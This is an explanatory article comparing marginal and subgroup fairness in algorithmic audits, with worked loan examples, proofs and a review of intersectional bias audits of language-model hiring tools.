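# Subgroup Fairness and Marginal Fairness: How Leaving Marginal Groups off an Audit List Can Hide Unfairness to Them

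## Groups, gaps and the list an auditor checks

A fairness audit compares how an automated decision system treats different groups of people. The system may approve loans, shortlist job applicants or predict which defendants will reoffend. The auditor takes a list of groups, computes a rate for each one (such as the share who get a loan) and looks for groups whose rate is far from the overall rate. Marginal fairness and subgroup fairness are two standards for such an audit, and they differ mainly in which groups are on the list. Marginal fairness concerns broad groups defined by one characteristic, such as all women, while subgroup fairness concerns narrower groups defined by several, such as older Black women.

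Suppose an auditor checks a lender's approval model, finds that the approval rate for every combination of sex, race and age band is close enough to the overall rate, and clears the model. Every woman belongs to a combination that passed, but published papers differ on whether this shows that the model treats women as a whole fairly. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on insurance pricing and reoffending scores, states that fairness across the combinations guarantees fairness on each characteristic alone. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on algorithms that sort people into clusters, gives a counterexample. Each paper is right about the quantity it defines, so the definitions have to come first.

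### Attributes, groups and gaps

A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age band, across which an auditor checks fairness. Let q be the number of sensitive attributes. A *full subgroup* consists of all the people with the same combination of values on these attributes. If each attribute has two values, there are 2^q full subgroups, so sex and race give four, and adding age band gives eight. Each person belongs to exactly one full subgroup.

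A *marginal group* consists of the people who share a value on some of the audited attributes, whatever their other values. Its *order* is the number of attributes it fixes. In an audit of sex, race and age band, "women" is a first-order marginal group and "Black women" (of any age) is a second-order one. "Black women over 40" fixes all three attributes, so it is a full subgroup. These labels depend on which attributes the audit includes, so "Black women" would be a full subgroup in an audit of only sex and race.

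The table shows an invented lender with 1,000 applicants and two sensitive attributes. Each cell gives the number of approvals, the number of applicants and the *selection rate*, which is the share of a group that receives the positive decision.

| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 of 100 (40%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| Men | 60 of 100 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
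| Both sexes | 100 of 200 (50%) | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

The four inner cells are the full subgroups. The first-order marginal groups sit in the margins of the table, which is where statisticians got the word. The row total for women is the number of Black women plus the number of white women. With any number of attributes, a marginal group is a union of full subgroups. Lee and colleagues define a marginal group as the set of all full subgroups that have a given value on a given attribute. If every attribute has two values, a first-order marginal group contains half of the full subgroups, a second-order group a quarter, and so on. With eight such attributes, "women" is a union of 128 full subgroups, some of which may have only a handful of members.

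There are two common ways to measure how far a group's rate is from the overall rate. The *unweighted gap* is the absolute difference between the two. For women in the table it is 52 minus 48, or 4 percentage points, and for Black women it is 12 points. The *size-weighted gap* is the unweighted gap multiplied by the group's share of the population. Women are half of the applicants, so their size-weighted gap is 2 points. Black women are a tenth of the applicants, so theirs is 1.2 points.

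The two measures rank the groups differently. Black women have by far the largest unweighted gap in the table, while women and men tie for the largest size-weighted gap, at 2 points. They tie because a group and its complement always have the same size-weighted gap. If one has fewer approvals than the overall rate would give it, the other must have equally many extra.

### The test of Kearns and colleagues

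The standard formal definition comes from computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft Research. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted a test that would catch unfairness to combinations of attributes in a system that looks fair on each attribute alone (the "gerrymandering" of the title). They start from a collection of groups, which they write as G. Each member g of the collection is a rule that looks at a person's sensitive attributes x and returns 1 if the person is in the group and 0 if not. For a classifier D, meaning any system that gives each person a yes or a no, they define two numbers for each group:

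- α(g), the group's share of the population;
- β(g), the absolute difference between the overall acceptance rate of D and its acceptance rate within the group.

The classifier passes at tolerance γ if every group g in G has a size-weighted gap of at most γ, that is, if α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ. Kearns and colleagues multiply by the group's share because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate well from a sample. They also give a version for false positives, the cases in which the classifier predicts yes but the true label is negative. In that version, the rates cover only people whose true label is negative, and α(g) becomes the share of the population who are both in the group and truly negative.

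With a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points, the lender in the table passes the test if G contains only the four full subgroups, since the largest size-weighted gap is 1.2 points (Black women and white men). If G also contains women and men, the lender fails, since their size-weighted gap is 2 points. The model, applicants, formula and tolerance are the same in both audits. So the claim "this model satisfies subgroup fairness" is incomplete without the list of groups the auditor checked, called the *audited collection* below.

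Kearns and colleagues leave the collection of groups open, but one kind they have in mind is the class of all conjunctions, in which any subset of attribute values defines a group. They illustrate it with Facebook's hate-speech policy, which, as the news organisation ProPublica described it in 2017, protected Black women as a separate class from Black people and from women. On this reading, the list includes both the marginal groups and the full subgroups. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) describes each group in the class by giving every attribute either one of its two values or a wildcard that means "any". "Woman, any race" is the group of all women, and "woman, Black" is a full subgroup.

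Another kind is the class of linear threshold groups. Each attribute has a weight, and the group is everyone whose weighted total exceeds a cutoff. If all the weight is on being a woman, the group is women. If being a woman and being Black have equal weights, and only the sum of the two exceeds the cutoff, the group is Black women. When the attributes are yes-or-no variables, this class contains every conjunction. It also contains many groups that have no everyday name, such as people who meet at least two out of five conditions.

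Kearns and colleagues used threshold groups in their experiment on the Communities and Crime dataset. Its 1,994 records describe American communities, and its 18 sensitive attributes are mostly numbers about race, such as the percentage of residents from a given racial group. The threshold class includes groups that depend on only one attribute, such as communities where more than a certain share of residents are Black.

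The collection G has to be limited, because if it held every possible set of people, the auditor could group together those the classifier got wrong, and any imperfect classifier would fail. Kearns and colleagues therefore require a structured class with a bounded VC dimension (a standard measure of how many different patterns a class of rules can pick out). Such a class can still be far too large to check group by group, so their auditor searches it by trying to predict the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. If some rule in G predicts the decisions noticeably better than always guessing the same decision would, that rule or its opposite defines a group with a large size-weighted gap.

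Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is as hard as a learning problem that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve both quickly and reliably in the worst case, even for simple conjunctions. In practice they used linear regression as a heuristic, so a clean audit means that the heuristic found no violation, which is a little weaker than showing that none exists. First-order marginal groups avoid this difficulty because q two-valued attributes give only 2q of them, and an auditor can check each one directly.

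*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) formally defined marginal fairness a few months later. A classifier is marginally fair if it passes the same test on every group defined by a single attribute value, that is, everyone with value a on attribute i, for each i and each a. As originally defined, marginal fairness and subgroup fairness are therefore the same test applied to a shorter and a longer list of groups. If the longer list includes every group on the shorter one, then by definition a classifier that passes the longer audit also passes the shorter one at the same tolerance.

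### How the marginal groups fell off the list

The later paper *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) compares three lists of groups. The "independent" groups are the first-order marginal groups, the "intersectional" groups are the full subgroups, and the "gerrymandering" groups are all the conjunctions, which include both of the others. With more than a few attributes, the lists differ greatly in size.

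| List | Each group fixes | Number of groups | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order marginal groups | one attribute | 2q | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| Full subgroups | every attribute | 2^q | 4 | 16 | 262,144 |
| All conjunctions | one or more attributes | 3^q − 1 | 8 | 80 | 387,420,488 |

(Yang and colleagues give the last count as 3^q. The difference of one is the conjunction with a wildcard in every place, which is the whole population and has a gap of zero by definition.)

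With two or more attributes, the list of full subgroups contains none of the first-order marginal groups. An auditor who works through all 262,144 entries in the last column never computes the rate for women. The auditor could calculate that rate from the entries, since the group of all women is a union of the listed subgroups, but the test as Kearns and colleagues wrote it applies to groups on the list, one at a time.

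In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) argued that an intersectional definition should protect Black women and also women as a whole. They noted that the test of Kearns and colleagues can do both if G includes the top-level groups as well as the full subgroups. However, the auditor must then list every higher-level group explicitly, and the number of entries grows at the rate in the bottom row of the table. Foulds and colleagues preferred their own measure, differential fairness, which limits the ratio between the rates of any two full subgroups and does not weight them by size. They showed that this measure makes the extra entries unnecessary.

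Much of the later literature kept the test but applied it to a shorter list of groups. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, define "the subgroups" as the 2^q full subgroups and subgroup fairness as similar treatment across them. When they compute what they call the measure of Kearns and colleagues on a small example with two attributes, they take the largest size-weighted gap over the four full subgroups only. The clustering paper of Lee and colleagues, which shares several authors with that one, also takes the maximum over the full subgroups. Their gap, which they describe as inspired by Kearns and colleagues, is again a group's share multiplied by its distance from the overall figure, but this distance adds up the differences over all the clusters, so with two clusters it is twice the ordinary gap. Both groups of researchers thus fix the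 collection G in the definition, whereas Kearns and colleagues left it for the auditor to choose.

Why this happened is hard to say, and it looks more like drift than decision. One possible source is a count in the original papers. Kearns and colleagues write, in a footnote about the Facebook example, that d attributes yield 2^d protected groups, and their empirical study repeats the figure for groups formed by intersecting d attributes. For two-valued attributes 2^d is exactly the number of full subgroups, and a reader who takes the count at face value will land on the middle row of the table. (It is also the number of ways to choose which attributes to mention, if only one value of each matters, and that may be closer to what the footnote had in mind.)

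The full subgroups also have the advantage of not overlapping, so each person is counted only once. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) mentions this advantage and adds that fairness to the full subgroups can control fairness on each attribute. Most people would presumably guess the same, and someone who believes it has little reason to keep the marginal groups on the list.

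The broader usage continues. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes subgroup fairness as a standard that holds over a large number of structured subgroups, and does not suggest that these must fix every attribute. Other authors avoid the clash by using a different term. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) contrasts marginal fairness with "intersectional" fairness, which it applies to all intersections of marginal groups. It keeps "statistical parity subgroup fairness" for the notion of Kearns and colleagues.

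### A list that the auditor fills

Kim and colleagues noticed that their narrow definition left marginal groups unprotected, and proposed a more general one. They call any set of full subgroups a *subgroup-subset* and write it W. {Black women} is a subgroup-subset with one element. {Black women, white women} is another, and is the group of all women. The definition also admits {Black women, white men}, which no conjunction of attribute values can describe. The auditor chooses a collection of subgroup-subsets, 𝒲, and for each W in it compares the system's predictions for people inside W with its predictions for everyone outside. The subgroup-subset fairness gap is the largest of these differences:

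Δ(𝒲) = the maximum, over all W in 𝒲, of ψ(predictions inside W, predictions outside W)

Here ψ is any measure of the distance between two distributions. The simplest is the difference between two selection rates. Kim and colleagues prefer measures that compare the whole spread of the scores, because two groups can have the same approval rate even when those approved in one group score just above the cutoff and those approved in the other score far above it. A system is subgroup-subset fair at level δ if the gap is at most δ.

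If 𝒲 contains only the 2^q full subgroups, this is subgroup fairness in the narrow sense, apart from the change in what each group is compared with. Adding the first-order marginal groups extends the audit to marginal fairness, and the second-order groups can be added in the same way. Kim and colleagues recommend including the first- and second-order marginal groups and every full subgroup above a minimum size, or *size threshold*.

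They compare a group's selection rate with the rate for the rest of the population, whereas Kearns and colleagues compare it with the rate for the whole population. For women in the loan table, the difference is 56 minus 48, or 8 points, against an unweighted gap of 4. Dividing the unweighted gap by one minus the group's share of the population gives the difference between the group and everyone else. This doubles the figure for a group that is half the population, but only raises it from 12 points to 13.3 for Black women, who are a tenth. The definition also doesn't weight differences by group size. It leaves groups below a size threshold off the list, whereas Kearns and colleagues keep small groups on and shrink their gaps. For the groups on the list, a tolerance of 2 points is therefore much stricter under this definition than under the one in Kearns and colleagues.

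The collection 𝒲 is equivalent to G when attributes take a finite number of values, because any rule that looks only at a person's attributes picks out a set of full subgroups, and any set of full subgroups corresponds to such a rule. Kim and colleagues add a different gap and a method for training a model against a long list with moderate resources. The auditor again chooses the list, as in 2018. Lee and colleagues apply the same approach to clustering, but with the size weight and overall rate of the original test.

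"Subgroup fairness" thus has two meanings in current use. In the broad sense, a system is subgroup-fair with respect to whatever collection of groups the auditor names. If women are in the collection, a pass covers them, and the claim that subgroup fairness doesn't imply marginal fairness is false. In the narrow sense, the collection contains only the full subgroups, and we may be unable to infer anything about women from a pass, as in the loan table. From here on, *subgroup fairness* has the narrow sense, meaning that every full subgroup's gap, weighted or unweighted, is below a stated tolerance. *Marginal fairness* is the same condition on the marginal groups, which are first-order unless another order is stated.

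Specifying the list resolves much of the apparent disagreement, but not the one between the two papers that gave opposite answers about women. Both use the narrow list but differ in the gap they allow. The insurance paper of Lee and colleagues requires predictions to be statistically independent of all the sensitive attributes jointly, so every full subgroup has a gap of exactly zero. The clustering paper of Lee and colleagues accepts any size-weighted gap up to a tolerance, so many subgroups can have small gaps in the same direction, each within the tolerance.

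## Why checking only marginal groups is not enough

Checking only marginal groups can save an auditor effort because they are few and large, but it can miss even the largest possible disparity between smaller subgroups. Kearns and colleagues motivated their definition with an example of this. Sex and race are independent and evenly split, so Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population. The classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

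| Acceptance rate | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four marginal groups have a gap of zero. Every full subgroup is 50 points from the overall rate, which is as far as a group can be when that rate is 50%. Weighting by size doesn't hide the problem here, because each subgroup is a quarter of the population and its weighted gap is still 12.5 points. This is the *fairness gerrymandering* that Kearns and colleagues wanted their test to detect.

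Checking error rates instead of acceptance rates doesn't help. If half the people in each full subgroup have a negative true label, the false positive rate is 50% for women, men, Black people and white people, but either 0% or 100% in each full subgroup.

### What the marginal rates leave open

Each marginal rate is an average over several subgroups, so a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. This can happen even when groups differ in size or their rates differ from 50%. The invented lender described earlier approved 40 of 100 Black women and 60 of 100 Black men. If it moved 40 approvals from Black women to white women and 40 from white men to Black men, it would approve no Black women and every Black man, but the rates for women (48%), men (56%), Black applicants (50%) and white applicants (52.5%) would not change.

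As the number of attributes grows, subgroup rates can vary in many more ways without changing the marginal rates. With q two-valued attributes, there are 2^q subgroup rates. If the group sizes are known, the first-order marginal rates determine only q + 1 independent quantities: the overall rate and one group's rate for each attribute (the rate for men follows from the overall rate and the rate for women). That leaves 2^q − q − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 1 out of 4 for two attributes, 11 out of 16 for four, and 262,125 out of 262,144 for eighteen.

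The free part is what statisticians call *interaction*. For people who have both value a on one attribute and value b on another, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, define it as

Δ(a, b) = average for people with both a and b − (overall average + shift of a + shift of b)

where the shift of a is the average for everyone with value a, minus the overall average. In the lender's original table, the shift is −4 points for women and −2 for Black applicants. Simple addition predicts a rate of 52 − 4 − 2 = 46% for Black women. The actual rate is 40%, so the interaction is −6 points. In the example of Kearns and colleagues every shift is zero, and each subgroup's gap of 50 points is all interaction.

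Adding the second-order marginal groups to the list would expose interactions between pairs of attributes, but not among three. With three independent, evenly split binary attributes, a classifier could accept only people who have the value 1 on an even number of them. Every first-order and second-order group would then have an acceptance rate of 50%, but every full subgroup would again have a rate of 0% or 100%.

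Subgroups can also have large gaps without any interaction, because small marginal gaps add up. Suppose women, Black applicants and older applicants are each 4 points below the overall rate. All three groups pass at a tolerance of 5 points, but with no interaction, these gaps add up to put older Black women 12 points below. A pass-or-fail check on each marginal group would miss this. An auditor could predict the 12-point gap from the marginal rates, but those rates contain no information about the interaction.

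### The 2018 experiments

The example is contrived, but Kearns and colleagues also tested on real data whether marginal fairness produces subgroup fairness. They trained linear classifiers in two ways. One method equalised false positive rates across groups defined by a single attribute, after splitting numerical attributes at their mean. The other equalised them across all linear threshold groups. The researchers then ran the same subgroup auditor on both sets of models and compared the size-weighted gaps at similar levels of prediction error.

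| Dataset | Rows | Sensitive attributes | Prediction | Subgroup unfairness after marginal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | High violent crime | Much worse than after subgroup training |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Passing the bar exam | Almost the same |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Income of $50,000 or more | Much worse |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Course performance | Worse, with no clear link to marginal unfairness |

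On the Communities and Crime dataset, a classifier trained only for accuracy had a size-weighted gap of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point difference in false positive rates for a group that is a tenth of the population. Subgroup training cut the gap to less than 0.005 but raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. Marginal training did increasingly worse than subgroup training as the fairness requirement became stricter.

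On every dataset except Student, marginal training also reduced subgroup unfairness, but by less than subgroup training did. On Student the differences were small in absolute terms: marginal training got subgroup unfairness down to 0.002 at best, while subgroup training got it to zero with a smaller increase in error. On Law School, marginal training was almost enough to achieve subgroup fairness too. Law School has only four sensitive attributes, but that doesn't explain the result, because Adult has three and showed a large difference between the two methods.

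These were small experiments with simple models. The researchers randomly cut the Law School and Adult datasets to much smaller sizes to balance the outcomes. They also measured everything on the training data, so the figures don't show how the models would treat new people.

Subgroup training corrected whatever unfairness the heuristic auditor found, so any unfairness the auditor missed could make the subgroup-trained models look fairer than they were. Kearns and colleagues checked for this on Communities and Crime by reducing the sensitive attributes to two and exhaustively searching a fine grid of groups. After 1,301 rounds of subgroup training, every size-weighted gap was below 0.0028. This is reassuring for two attributes, but it is hard to know how well it generalizes to eighteen.

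### When marginal fairness limits subgroup unfairness

The mixed results across datasets led Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, to ask when marginal rates are informative about full subgroups. They measure subgroup unfairness as the logarithm of the highest subgroup rate divided by the lowest, without weighting by size, and take the worst case over the possible decisions. They measure the marginal unfairness of an attribute in the same way, but compare only the groups defined by that attribute's values.

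Their exact result requires the attributes to be independent of one another in the whole population and also among people who received the same decision. The reason is visible from Bayes' rule. A subgroup's acceptance rate equals the overall rate, times the subgroup's share of accepted people, divided by its share of the population. Under independence, both shares break up into one factor per attribute, which gives

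rate of subgroup (a₁, …, a_q) = overall rate × the product, over all attributes k, of (rate of a_k ÷ overall rate)

If women are accepted at 0.9 times the overall rate and Black applicants at 0.8 times, Black women are accepted at 0.72 times the overall rate. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so subgroup unfairness is at most the sum of the marginal unfairness on each attribute. If all the marginal gaps are zero, so are all the subgroup gaps.

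Subgroups defined by several attributes can exceed a tolerance that each attribute meets separately. Suppose the lower rate is 90% of the higher one on each of five attributes, and these ratios multiply. The worst-treated full subgroup then has 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the rate of the best-treated one.

Marginal fairness does not guarantee subgroup fairness, even when the protected attributes are independent in the population. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, sex and race are independent, but every accepted man is Black and every accepted woman is white. Molina and Loiseau give a milder version, with subgroup acceptance rates of 75% and 25% instead of 100% and 0%. The attributes are still independent and the marginal gaps are still zero.

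Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data almost never meet both conditions. For yes-or-no decisions, the conditions also allow at most one attribute to have a marginal gap. If accepted people are more often male and also more often white than rejected people, combining the two pools makes sex and race correlated in the population, which the conditions rule out. An auditor who cares only about the positive decision can drop the requirement for rejected people. The product formula still holds, and several attributes can then have gaps.

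For the general case, they bound a weaker quantity. Pick a decision at random, and then pick two people at random from among those who received it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the log ratio between the rates of their two subgroups is at most

(2√2 ÷ √δ) × s\* + the sum of the marginal log ratios

where the sum is again the worst case over decisions. The term s\* measures how far the data are from the two independence conditions. It is zero when both hold, and it grows as the actual shares of the combinations depart more unevenly from the shares that independence would predict.

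The bound is valid for any classifier, but the multiplier is large, about 8.9 at the experiments' value of δ = 0.1. An s\* of only 0.1 adds 0.89 to the log ratio, so one subgroup's rate could be 2.4 times another's even if every marginal gap is zero.

Molina and Loiseau trained a classifier to predict poverty on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census and tested 12 different sets of eight sensitive attributes. They acknowledge that their bounds on subgroup unfairness were loose. Adding up the marginal unfairness gave a better estimate, which was reasonably close to the true subgroup unfairness on average. However, they could only use sets of attributes for which every subgroup defined by all eight attributes included people who received each decision. This excluded the sparse combinations where an auditor most needs an approximation.

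The sum did badly on synthetic data with ten attributes, where the researchers drew the probabilities for each subgroup at random. Each marginal rate was an average over 512 subgroups, so the random differences between subgroups cancelled out. All the marginal rates came out near one half and the sum was close to zero, however unequal the subgroups were.

As a compromise, they also propose merging attributes into joint ones wherever the data allow it. For example, an auditor might treat sex and race as a single attribute with four values and keep age separate. Their algorithm repeatedly merges the pair of attributes (or of already merged sets) that lowers s\* the most, and stops when any further merger would leave a combination without enough data. With 2,000 records, this improved on the plain sum. Merging works because the auditor measures some of the interactions directly, which amounts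 to putting combined groups back on the list.

### Combined effects in recent audits

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 as a hiring tool by having it score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with names that signalled sex and race. Black candidates scored 0.074 points below white candidates on average, a difference of only marginal statistical significance. But Black men scored 0.303 points below white men, while Black women scored 0.156 points above white women. The overall difference is small because it is roughly the average of these two, which partly offset each other.

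The effects are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cutoff. If employers advanced candidates who scored 80 or more, about 35% would pass. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of comparable white men, and Black women's would be 1.7 points higher. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) extends the test to four others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reports that most of the five penalised Black men.

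A test of the face-matching software that British police use to search their national database showed a much larger difference. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the software at one of its lower settings wrongly matched 0.04% of white subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Checking race alone would have revealed that gap but not the one between Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%).

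A model can pass a fairness check on gender and on race separately but fail on the two combined. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, and divided the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. DeepSeek R1 had a ratio of 0.850 by gender and 0.809 by race, but 0.620 for the two combined.

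The accumulation of the two single-attribute disparities might explain most of this. Multiplying their ratios, as in Molina and Loiseau's formula, gives 0.69, which is within the margin of error of the measured ratio (0.620 ± 0.084). The smallest ratio among many small groups also tends to be lower by chance than the smallest among a few large groups.

There are other reasons for caution. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, a company whose own hiring model came out best in the comparison. Their single and combined rates also appear to cover different people. GPT-4o selected 68.5% of white candidates, yet 74.0% of white women and 69.9% of white men, which is impossible if the three figures describe the same candidates. (Some people probably reported their race but not their gender.)

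To study how much of the combined bias that audits report is really interaction, Rahul and colleagues had 13 open language models rate the personality and mental health of 10,000 invented Indian people who varied on six attributes. Many audits flag a combination of attributes if its results are further from average than those of either attribute alone, but this can happen when the separate effects simply add. If a model rates women 3 points more anxious and Muslims 4 points more depressed, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference (by Pythagoras), further than for either attribute alone, even without any interaction.

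On artificial data that contained no interactions, this common criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs of values. The researchers' test, which compares each pair with the additive prediction, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. On the models' real answers, the common criterion flagged 7.1% of pairs and the new test flagged 3.0%, with only about nine pairs per model flagged by both. The common criterion therefore overcounted interactions and also missed real ones. In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation.

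The 3.0% figure is probably too low, because Rahul and colleagues chose a strict threshold to avoid false alarms and some combinations were too rare to test. When they changed only the identity labels of the same invented people, they found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The main test had too little data to detect it. Their study measures the traits that models attribute to people, so interactions in actual decisions could be more or less common.

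Combining attributes sometimes adds very little. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no evidence of an interaction between race and gender in an experiment on recruitment language. Labelling a persona Asian, Hispanic or Black lowered its score by 0.35 to 0.87 points, which checking race alone would have found. Men and women of the same race differed by at most 0.16 points.

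An auditor can't know in advance which situation applies, and some auditors collect the data needed to find out but don't publish it. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models matched applications from Black men, Black women, white men and white women, but reported only the race gap and the gender gap. GPT-5.4-mini looks almost even-handed, with gaps of 0.14 points by race and 0.11 by gender, neither distinguishable from zero.

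The published counts are consistent with gender gaps within each race that are much larger than the overall gap. There were 24,024 pairs of a man and a woman for each race. Across both races, the model chose only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684. If all the pairs where it chose only the man were Black and all the pairs where it chose only the woman were white, Black men would be 7 points ahead of Black women and white men 7 points behind white women, but the overall gender gap would still be 0.11 points. Nothing suggests that the split is so extreme, but ruling it out would require the rates for all four combinations of race and gender.

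## When fairness to every subgroup does guarantee marginal fairness

Inferring from full subgroups to marginal groups is much safer than the reverse. If Gao, Jiang and Yan had published the rate for each of the four combinations, readers could have worked out the race gap and the gender gap. A marginal group's rate is an average of the rates of the full subgroups inside it, so it can't be further from the overall rate than the furthest of those subgroup rates.

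### The averaging proof

The invented lender approved 40% of its 100 Black women applicants and 50% of its 400 white women applicants. Black women are a fifth of the women, so the approval rate for women is

(1/5 × 40%) + (4/5 × 50%) = 48%

The general case works in the same way. Let M be a marginal group that consists of k full subgroups. Write r for the overall rate, r_i for the rate of subgroup i, and w_i for that subgroup's share of the people in M. The shares add up to 1, and the rate of M is w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k. Subtracting r from both sides gives

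r_M − r = w₁(r₁ − r) + … + w_k(r_k − r)

If every subgroup is within a tolerance t of the overall rate, each bracket lies between −t and t. Their weighted average does too, so M is also within t.

The proof doesn't depend on how large the subgroups are or how the attributes are related. It also covers second-order marginal groups and any other union of full subgroups, such as {Black women, white men}. If every full subgroup is within 5 points of the overall rate, then women as a whole are too, so nobody needs to check them separately at that tolerance.

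The marginal gap is usually well below the limit, because subgroups above the overall rate offset those below it. It reaches the limit only if every subgroup in the marginal group is off by the full tolerance in the same direction. Kim and colleagues give an example with two attributes and four subgroups of ten people each. Their model makes a positive prediction for 90% of the people with one value of the first attribute and 10% of those with the other, whatever the second attribute. The overall rate is 50%, so every full subgroup has an unweighted gap of 40 points, and so do both marginal groups on the first attribute. (Kim and colleagues present this as a case in which subgroup fairness fails to protect a marginal group, but that is only true after weighting the subgroup gaps by size.)

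Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, proved the result for marginal groups of every order. Dropping an attribute merges groups in pairs, and the rate of each merged group lies between the rates of its two parts. Dropping an attribute therefore cannot raise the highest rate on the list or lower the lowest.

In simulated data where every group had the same true rate, the estimated rates converged quickly as attributes were removed. They converged more slowly in the Adult census data, with sex, race, age and marital status as the attributes. Slower convergence would be expected if some of the differences in income are associated with a single attribute, because averaging over the other attributes doesn't cancel them.

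The proof requires every full subgroup that has members to pass. An empty subgroup has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the result. The proof also requires unweighted gaps, since weighting by size lets small subgroups be much further from the overall rate. The subgroup rates must be true rates, because a noisy estimate can pass when the true rate would not.

Within a single dataset, a marginal group's rate is exactly the weighted average of its subgroups' rates, as long as all the rates are computed from raw counts of the same people. The GPT-4o figures from Anzenberg and colleagues don't fit this average, so they could not all describe the same candidates.

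### Error rates and ratios

A false positive rate is also an average, but only over the people who would default. Suppose the lender approved 10 of the 50 Black women who would default (20%) and 5 of the 100 white women who would default (5%). The false positive rate for women is then 15 out of 150, or 10%. Black women have a weight of a third in this average because they are a third of the women who would default, even though they are a fifth of all the women. The proof only requires weights that add up to 1, so it also works for false positive rates.

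Filippi and colleagues extend their theorem in this way to true positive rates, accuracy and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). The proof works for any measure that is one total divided by another, if each total is the sum of the subgroups' totals. This includes the F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance, even though it doesn't look much like an average.

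Yang and colleagues give a more abstract condition that covers any *quasiconvex* measure of unfairness. A measure is quasiconvex if its value for a mixture of two groups is never higher than the larger of the two groups' values.

Passing a ratio test on subgroups also guarantees passing it on marginal groups, because every marginal rate lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates. If the lowest subgroup rate is at least 80% of the highest, the lowest marginal rate is at least 80% of the highest marginal rate. Failing the test on subgroups doesn't guarantee failing it on marginal groups, though. The lender's lowest subgroup rate is only 67% of its highest (40% against 60%), but its rate for women is 86% of its rate for men.

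### The theorem for differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues proposed a ratio test of this kind. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every decision and every pair of full subgroups, the ratio between their rates for that decision is between exp(−ε) and exp(ε). If ε is zero, all the subgroups have the same rate for each decision. An ε of 0.2231 corresponds to the 80% rule, since exp(−0.2231) = 0.8, but the test is stricter than the usual form of that rule because it applies to refusals as well as approvals. A lender that approves 99% of one subgroup and 96% of another passes the 80% rule on approvals, but it refuses the second subgroup four times as often, so its ε is at least ln 4, or about 1.39.

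Foulds and colleagues proved that a system that is ε-differentially fair across the full subgroups is also ε-differentially fair across the groups formed by any smaller set of the attributes. By the same averaging argument as before, dropping an attribute can't raise the highest rate or lower the lowest rate for any decision, so the logarithm of their ratio can't grow.

They illustrate the theorem with invented admissions figures for a "University X", adapted from a medical study of kidney stones.

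| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

Across the four full subgroups, ε is 1.511, because the university refuses 31.3% of gender B in race 2 but only 6.9% of gender A in race 1, a ratio of about 4.5. ε falls to 0.867 for race alone and 0.233 for gender alone, and these figures also come from the refusals.

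On the real Adult data, ε was 0.218 for nationality, 0.919 for race, 1.027 for gender and 1.975 for all three combined. Subgroup unfairness is always at least as large as the largest marginal unfairness. Molina and Loiseau, who use the same logarithm of a ratio, show that under their independence conditions it is also at most the sum of the marginal unfairnesses. That sum is 2.163 for Adult, so the combined figure is between the two limits. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the combined figure of 1.316 exceeds the sum of 1.026 for race and gender, so the independence conditions presumably fail there.

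According to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Morina and colleagues extended differential fairness in 2019 to other criteria, including false positive rates and equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates across groups). The averaging argument also covers these criteria, because each one constrains rates within a fixed set of people.

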